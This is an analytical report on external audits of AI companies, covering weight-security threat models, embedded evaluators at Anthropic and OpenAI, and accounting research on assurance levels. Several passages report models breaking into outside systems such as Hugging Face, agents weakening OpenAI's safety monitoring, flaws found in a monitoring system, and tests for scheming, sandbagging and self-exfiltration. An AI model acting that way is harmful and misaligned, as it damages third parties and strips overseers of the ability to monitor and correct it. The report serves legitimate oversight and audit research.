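The recommendations also introduce an exclusion under which companies subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic could leave it out of the threat model even though Google is both a host and a competitor. This exclusion assumes good faith, because a company can follow safety rules faithfully and still want a rival's technology, and the rules may not cover the theft of model weights.

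A company can improve its security without changing the label. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would reduce the number of human and automated accounts with access to model weights or customer data, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That should shrink the excluded group without changing the policy's wording. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its safety roadmap, as it was building more of its own. In November, it announced highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

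Between 2025 and 2026, "meets ASL-3" could therefore have meant several different promises and states of security. ASL-2 changed in a similar way in October 2024, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. An auditor who reports that a company meets its own standard should give the standard's version and date and copy its list of attackers into the report, because the company may later remove the list from the policy.

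### Other companies and the European code

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't require defences designed to stop insiders, so Google DeepMind's recommendation for the weapons threat is weaker against insiders than ASL-3, which at least covers employees without access to the weights. Because RAND defines the levels, Google DeepMind can't redefine the attackers itself, although "roughly in line" leaves room for interpretation.

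The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes security mainly by types of control, such as access management, layered defences and independent audits, and does not rank attackers as RAND does. An auditor could confirm that the controls exist, but a customer could not tell from the framework whether they are meant to stop a criminal gang, a researcher with access or a foreign intelligence service. Because the framework does not list attackers, it also has no explicit exclusion for critics to examine.

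The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to set a "security goal" that names the threat actors their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed.

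A signatory therefore can't leave out insiders, but the code does not specify how much access or skill the insider must have. A company would have a weak case for covering only insiders with no access to the weights, because an appendix to the code calls for background checks on people who have, or might obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models. Those are largely the people Anthropic's footnote excluded. The appendix also treats a model that might copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the defences were adequate.

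Signing the code does not require a company to rewrite its voluntary policy. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company could therefore name one set of attackers for European regulators and a different set, or none, in the policy its customers read.

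## What outside audits of AI companies have covered so far

The outside evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 mostly studied whether a model might work against its developer, whether the developer would notice, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Their work therefore treats the model as the main adversary, whereas the companies' own security standards focus mostly on thieves. The company is a possible second adversary, because it supplies most of the evidence and has a say in what the evaluators publish.

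Before these arrangements began, outsiders usually tested models and saw little of the companies. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them test the models with their own methods. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. Such tests are at AAL-1, the lowest of the four audit levels.

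### METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

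Three kinds of information are off limits to METR: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak details of the architecture, though it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question requires it. The exclusion of privileged material seems to matter only if the company is dishonest. It could then discuss an embarrassing incident solely with its lawyers, and METR would have no right to see the discussion.

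METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents or practices at Anthropic without the company being able to veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two organisations set in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These are the strongest publication rights of any evaluator at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third tier.

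When reviewers need a company's approval to publish, the public record can be distorted even if every published review is accurate. Suppose a company has a serious fault that any one reviewer has a 30% chance of missing. If the company commissions three independent reviews and approves only favourable ones, the chance that it has at least one to publish rises from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Readers of a first-tier review would therefore want to know how many others the company had commissioned. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has suppressed a review, and SecureBio has published one of an earlier risk report.

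Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

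| Assessor | Agreed task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Covers one training run |
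| Transluce | Spend six weeks on site examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Leaving them out could be a large omission, since ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed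 a loss of control.

None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. Apollo does test four specific claims about OpenAI's models, such as that they have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is closer to an audit than an open-ended search for problems would be, because a claim can turn out to be false. But all four assessments could produce favorable results without anyone checking whether a criminal gang or a bribed engineer could steal the weights.

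### Talking to employees

In interviews, evaluators can learn of problems that nobody wrote down. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish the claim on the engineer's word alone, and must either confirm it independently or obtain a formal statement from OpenAI, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

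The rule keeps rumours out of the report and puts the company on record, but it may also let OpenAI learn which employee raised the problem. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know the subject from their close involvement in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason for dismissing them was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals might discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

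Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

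Companies have security reasons to limit access. They worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit an evaluator who has an employee's access. A list of approved contacts can help protect secrets, but it also lets OpenAI decide whose account the evaluators hear first. A company could reduce the risk of leaks in other ways. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI in the summer, staff accompanied the visitors on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to the visitors never left the building. Anthropic keeps the work of METR's embedded team from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

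### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It therefore nearly meets the AAL-3 requirement that someone other than the company fund the audit.

Anthropic's other large arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose in September as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

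As a big customer, Accenture has its own reasons to want Anthropic's product to be safe, so the relationship is not purely a conflict of interest. It could still make Accenture reluctant to recommend anything that would delay a release or take a useful model away. Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but it has built its programming work around Claude Code and could find that harder to give up.

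At OpenAI, the doubtful case is Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good independently, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. Research that helps OpenAI's staff improve their models may well make those models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent assurance.

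### Right conclusion, weak evidence

Most of the embedded assessments have not produced reports yet, but several earlier engagements have, and those reports show how evaluators deal with gaps. In one engagement, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued in that section that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

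METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

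The absence of reports is fairly good evidence here because Opus 4.6 was available to customers, and a customer who had automated a whole field of research would probably have been noticed. It would be much weaker evidence about a model that only the company's staff could use. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would also leave out that METR based its agreement on later evidence, not on Anthropic's argument.

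According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used non-public material, including a draft internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions, both from a previous review. In a 2025 pilot review, METR had likewise used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An evaluator can compare such answers with one another and with the documents, but if the same people wrote all of them, their agreement adds little assurance.

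### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR had much more access to Anthropic later in the year. From mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. It had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

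Access let METR find that the acceleration was greater than the August report implied, something its readers had no way to tell. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The public can check little of the analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it meant. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work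 harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster.

That reason is plausible, and the redactions did not reduce what METR knew, but they did limit what anyone else could conclude. A redacted audit can give the auditor high assurance and readers much less, because readers have to trust the auditor's judgment, here about evidence that two sets of experts found ambiguous. Readers may see more under the narrower redaction rules for METR's embedded team. But Anthropic still counts information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and questions about the pace of research depend heavily on both.

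Accountants also keep most of their evidence private, but investors can rely on their reports because accountants follow established methods, so an investor knows roughly what a clean opinion involves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such methods exist for judging whether people might lose control of AI. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. In her view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If she is right, hiding the evidence does more harm in AI than in accounting, because other researchers need that evidence to work out which methods can be trusted.

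### Monitoring and the July attack

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, about three months before the October summary, although OpenAI was expanding it while they tested it.

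OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. This was a step back from METR's pilot with four companies in the spring, in which METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a summary is short because little else mattered or because the company removed something.

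The higher audit levels assume that monitoring works. In October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the investigation relies largely on the investigators' own words. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators and the critic of Anthropic's ASL-3 revision, wrote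 that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that there was no good way yet to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

Human auditors sample records because they can't read them all, and statisticians can estimate what a random sample is likely to miss. An AI agent can read every record and still overlook the important one, and its error rate on a new kind of incident is unknown. The investigators could have checked more of the agents' work if they had spent more days on site.

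### Where these assessments fall on the AAL scale

The levels in this table are rough judgments based on the published terms, not ratings by the evaluators.

| Assessment | What remained untested or on trust | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February risk report | The other sections of the report, and the accuracy of the company's answers | AAL-1 |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Changes after 21 July, and whether the fixes worked | AAL-1 in length, AAL-2 in access |
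| The Hugging Face inquiry | Much of what the AI agents had analysed | Short of AAL-1 in time on site |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Whether the company's data were complete | AAL-2, on one question |

Two of the four audits don't fit a single level, because the evaluators saw a lot of the company's internal material in very little time. On the scale, access and time increase together, but a company that worries about leaks may prefer to show outsiders a lot for a few days under supervision. In the monitoring review, the evaluators read the code, which is more access than AAL-1 implies, but they had less time than AAL-2 implies.

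METR's embedded team at Anthropic might eventually rank higher than any of these. It has broad access, strong publication rights and its own funding. It still falls short of AAL-3, because Anthropic has excluded three categories of information and no oversight body is involved. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but the work covers only whether models subvert their controls. Neither company can yet cite the team's existence as evidence that its models are safe, because that existence is not itself a finding.

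### What the rules require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Auditors may therefore start work before they have an agreed benchmark for those controls, and the companies could shape the first audits by proposing their own benchmarks.

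Anthropic describes its commitment under the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and that its four new assessments support that commitment. Neither company mentions an assurance level or a type of attacker in its description. Both descriptions would cover a three-week test through an API or several years of unrestricted access, and a test against amateurs or one against a foreign intelligence service. A customer who hears that a company has kept its commitment therefore can't tell how thorough the assessment was or which attackers it considered.

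California has not yet decided whether to define an adequate audit, so it has set no assurance level, and the audits that Illinois will require are more than a year away. An auditor could test a company against the attackers that the European code of practice requires it to name, but none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to do this.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, each company negotiates the terms separately with each evaluator. An evaluator can apply pressure mainly by refusing the job or describing the restrictions publicly, but its right to describe them is also negotiated.

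## How readers understand levels and exclusions

Even when an evaluator is free to describe every restriction, an exclusion can still mislead readers, but only those who miss or misjudge the description. This is true whether the excluded adversary is a thief, the company or the model. Accounting researchers have studied such misunderstandings since the 1970s, mostly among investors and bankers, so applying their results to customers of AI companies takes some guesswork.

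### Whether investors can tell the levels apart

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students (standing in for ordinary investors) a fictional electronics company's report on its water use, along with an auditor's report on it. In the limited assurance version, the auditor gave no opinion and warned that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". In the reasonable assurance version, the auditor had carried out an examination and gave an opinion. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before rating, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water figures were fairly stated, accurate and complete.

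| Average confidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students distinguished the levels about half as sharply as the auditors did. They trusted limited assurance more than the auditors did, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the two groups roughly agreed on reasonable assurance. Most companies that buy assurance on sustainability reports choose limited assurance, the level where the two groups differed. The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, since the figures were invented and nobody can say how much confidence they deserve.

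The gap came mainly from the questions about fairness and accuracy. On completeness, students who saw the limited report averaged about 5.9 and auditors about 5.7. That is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about exclusions, although the question was about missing water data, not threats the auditor had left out.

Another experiment produced the opposite order. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 American non-professional investors. When the assurance report on sustainability was separate from the one on the company's finances, participants found the information more credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, and were more willing to invest. When a single report covered both subjects, the level made no difference. An earlier version of the work, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance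 Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017), reported that participants thought the limited report conveyed more assurance. Dilla and colleagues suspect that slight changes in wording can cause this. Perhaps laypeople take "nothing has come to our attention" to mean that there are no problems, and "reasonable" to mean that the auditor has reservations.

*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) found that MBA and doctoral students in Egypt ranked the assurance levels in the intended order. They even reacted better to reasonable assurance from a firm outside the audit profession than to limited assurance from an audit firm. Readers can evidently use a level when they notice it and understand the wording. But Bhaskar's participants first had to pass a short quiz on the level, which customers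 rarely do.

### Noticing the level without acting on it

Bankers may understand differences in assurance level and still not act on them when lending. *The Economic Effect of Differing Levels of Auditor Assurance* (Francis and Bandyopadhyay, 2009) describes a 1983 experiment in which 98 loan officers thought audited accounts more likely to be free of material errors than accounts with less assurance or none, but the level had no effect on whether they would lend or at what interest rate. *The Effect of Auditor Attestation and Tolerance for Ambiguity* (Davidson and Wright, 2001) reports a similar result with 75 lending officers. The officers' tolerance for ambiguity affected their decisions on a hypothetical loan, but the level of assurance didn't.

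Samples of this size can miss small effects. A bank also has other protections, such as collateral, while a customer choosing an AI model may have fewer. If that customer reads "limited assurance" and signs the same contract anyway, the label has not affected the decision.

### What readers think the audit covered

The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects of audits and what auditors undertake to do. The part of it closest to the problem of exclusions concerns which pages of a report the auditor checked. In *Another Piece Of The "Expectations Gap"*, Bedard, Sutton and colleagues (2012) surveyed professional and non-professional investors about companies' annual reports. Many in both groups wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements, though professionals made this mistake less often. The survey also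 found some evidence that investors used certain kinds of information more often when they thought an auditor had checked it.

Readers can make the same mistake with an AI company's risk report. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August report, and a reader who hears of an outside review could easily assume it covers the whole report.

In a discussion in Pivot Magazine (2019), Karyn Brooks argued that the gap was the fault of people who don't read the auditor's report, which she considered fairly clear. Eric Turner answered that investors at a recent round table had not fully understood the auditor's involvement, although several of them were accountants. If accountants misjudge the scope of financial audits, customers will probably misjudge the scope of AI audits, which have no settled form.

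In *The audit expectation gap* (2020), Quick reviewed 88 articles, mostly surveys, and found that the most common gap concerns fraud. Readers often expect auditors to find fraud, and don't consider that it is harder to detect than error because people hide it. They also tend to assume that auditors provide absolute assurance and check everything instead of a sample. In AI audits, auditors cannot rule out deception by the company at either of the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. Readers are therefore likely to overlook the limitation that matters most if the company is dishonest.

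Some of these expectations are reasonable. Quick uses accounting researcher Brenda Porter's distinction between expectations that auditors could never meet and those they could meet but don't, either because the standards don't require it or because the auditors do poor work. Better explanations address only the first kind. An AI auditor could in principle look for a hidden training run, so if a customer expects that, the answer may be to change the audit.

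Explaining audits to readers has had mixed results. According to Quick, education narrows the expectation gap but does not close it, and experiments cast doubt on whether longer audit reports help. In one such experiment, Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012, *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*) gave German auditors and users of accounts either a bare opinion or an opinion with the explanations the standard required. The explanations did not shrink the gap. A page on scope at the back of an AI audit report may also do little to correct readers' misunderstandings.

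### The rules when scope is restricted

The IAASB's ISAE 3000 requires auditors to identify the level of assurance in every report and, where appropriate, describe significant inherent limitations in measuring the subject. If they give limited assurance, they must also state that it is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Auditors may give conclusions on different aspects of the subject at different levels. For example, an AI auditor could give reasonable assurance that a company's defences stop amateurs and limited assurance that they stop criminals.

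Before the work begins, the auditor must also refuse the job in two cases, unless the law requires them to go ahead. The first is when the client wants restrictions so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion. The second is when the law dictates the wording of the report, readers might misunderstand it, and no added explanation would help. This second rule makes readers' misunderstandings partly the auditor's responsibility.

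Audits of financial statements have a parallel standard, ISA 705, for when a company withholds evidence. The auditor first asks the company to lift the restriction, then tells the people who oversee management and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If a gap remains and could be material but is confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified ("except for") opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws or, if that isn't feasible, gives no opinion (a "disclaimer"). By analogy, missing access logs might lead to a qualified opinion on the security of model weights, while a refusal to list training runs might justify a disclaimer on the whole company.

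These rules have a gap that matters for AI. The auditor has to qualify the conclusion if theft by staff is in scope and the company refuses to hand over the logs, but the conclusion can be clean if the two agree at the start to exclude that threat, even though the auditor knows no more about the staff in that case. The IAASB's minimum contents for a report don't include a list of excluded threats, so a reader may have to infer the exclusion from the description of the subject.

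SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a service company's controls over security and related matters, handle one common exclusion, the controls of the company's own suppliers, more openly. Suppose an AI company keeps its model weights with a cloud host. Under the "carve-out" method, the company's description of its system identifies the services it gets from the host but leaves out the host's own controls, and the auditor doesn't test them. The description also lists the kinds of controls the company assumes the host has. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor examines the relevant controls at both companies.

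A carve-out is reasonable if the host has its own report, but the customer needs to read both reports and check that the host's covers what the other relies on. In the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, Habryka was concerned about the cloud hosts' own staff, and a clean SOC 2 report with the host carved out would not have addressed that concern.

### Proposals for AI audit reports

Shea Brown of the AI auditing firm BABL AI thinks the field should adopt the accountants' framework instead of inventing its own. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that the European Commission modelled its audits of very large online platforms on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Audit firms could check the platforms' procedures, but largely lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved. Brown also wants more specific claims. An auditor can test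 whether a hiring system's selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance, but not whether the system "is fair". Claims that a system is "secure" also need to be more specific, because they usually don't say which attacker it is secure against.

Brown's firm has a commercial interest in the question. Some readers in the experiments took the framework's wording to mean the opposite of what was intended. AI auditors could adopt its rules on evidence and independence but write their conclusions in plainer language.

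Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for audit reports that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it stays valid. A finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption failed, and a major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review.

The advantage of automatic expiry is that readers don't need to understand why a finding no longer holds. It works well for visible changes, such as connecting a model to a new tool, if someone tells the customers who have already read the report. It works badly when a finding assumes that the company is honest, because nobody has a reason to withdraw the finding if the company successfully deceives its auditors.

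Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, applied the worry about scope to the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, a November article for Fortune (Desai, 2026). She warned that when an assessor leaves out major risks, customers could take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system. Her warning fits what Bedard and colleagues found among investors. Desai wants reports to state their scope and limitations clearly, and executives to ask what the assessor excluded before they buy. Schellman sells AI assurance, so it would profit from some of her remedies, such as accreditation for assessors.

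Where the exclusions appear may matter as much as whether they appear. Companies quote conclusions in announcements, as Microsoft did when it advertised EAL4 for Windows 2000 without stating the evaluation's assumptions. An exclusion in the same sentence or paragraph as the conclusion is harder to omit from a quotation than one on page 40. The IAASB's rules similarly require the conclusion, when appropriate, to give the context in which to read it.

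### Whether a list of exclusions helps attackers

One objection to a detailed list of exclusions is that it shows attackers where to strike. In the earlier example of ten routes to a company's weights, knowing which route was unaudited made a thief about five times as likely to succeed.

Naming the excluded attacker publicly while keeping the weaknesses confidential, as the nuclear rules suggest, answers most of this objection. A foreign intelligence service learns little from "We did not test attacks by foreign intelligence services", but "We did not test the backup server in Oregon" might save it weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. If the company can close the gap, the auditor can publish the details afterwards.

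Keeping exclusions secret offers no such benefit when the company is the adversary, because the company already knows them. The case is harder when the adversary is the audited model, because a published description of the tests that auditors omit could end up in the training data of later models. This is some reason to withhold the details of tests for sandbagging, but customers can still learn whether the auditor ran any.

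### A vague conclusion rewritten

Suppose an AI company announces: "Independent experts have assessed our safeguards and found that our model weights are well protected." The auditors behind this invented example could have written:

> From 3 August to 30 October 2026, ten of us tried to copy the weights of the company's main model, with the skills of a criminal gang and a budget of $1 million. Every attempt failed. We did not test attacks by foreign intelligence services or by staff who already have access to the weights, and we did not examine the company's cloud host. This report gives no assurance on those points. Our assurance is moderate (AAL-2). We checked samples of the company's records and assumed that the company was not deceiving us. The company had planted ten weaknesses to test us, and we found six. Our assurance lapses on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the company moves the weights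 or changes who can reach them.

The auditors describe the attacker in words because using the label "OC3" would overstate what the audit covers. RAND includes insiders in that class, but the audit excludes the insiders with the most access.

Readers can judge how good the search was by the share of planted weaknesses the auditors found. If a reader thought there was a 30% chance that such a gang could copy the weights, and the auditors then found 60% of the planted weaknesses but no real ones, the chance falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. This assumes that the auditors raise no false alarms and that real weaknesses are no harder to find than planted ones.

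The new version is several times as long as the old one, and the German experiment gives reason to doubt that extra text helps. But that experiment tested standard paragraphs about what auditors and managers do, whereas the new version describes one company and what could still go wrong there. An auditor could test the new version by showing it to half of a group of buyers, showing the old one to the other half, and asking everyone how likely a foreign intelligence service would be to get the weights. If both halves gave the same answer, the new version would be just as misleading as the old one, despite being more accurate.
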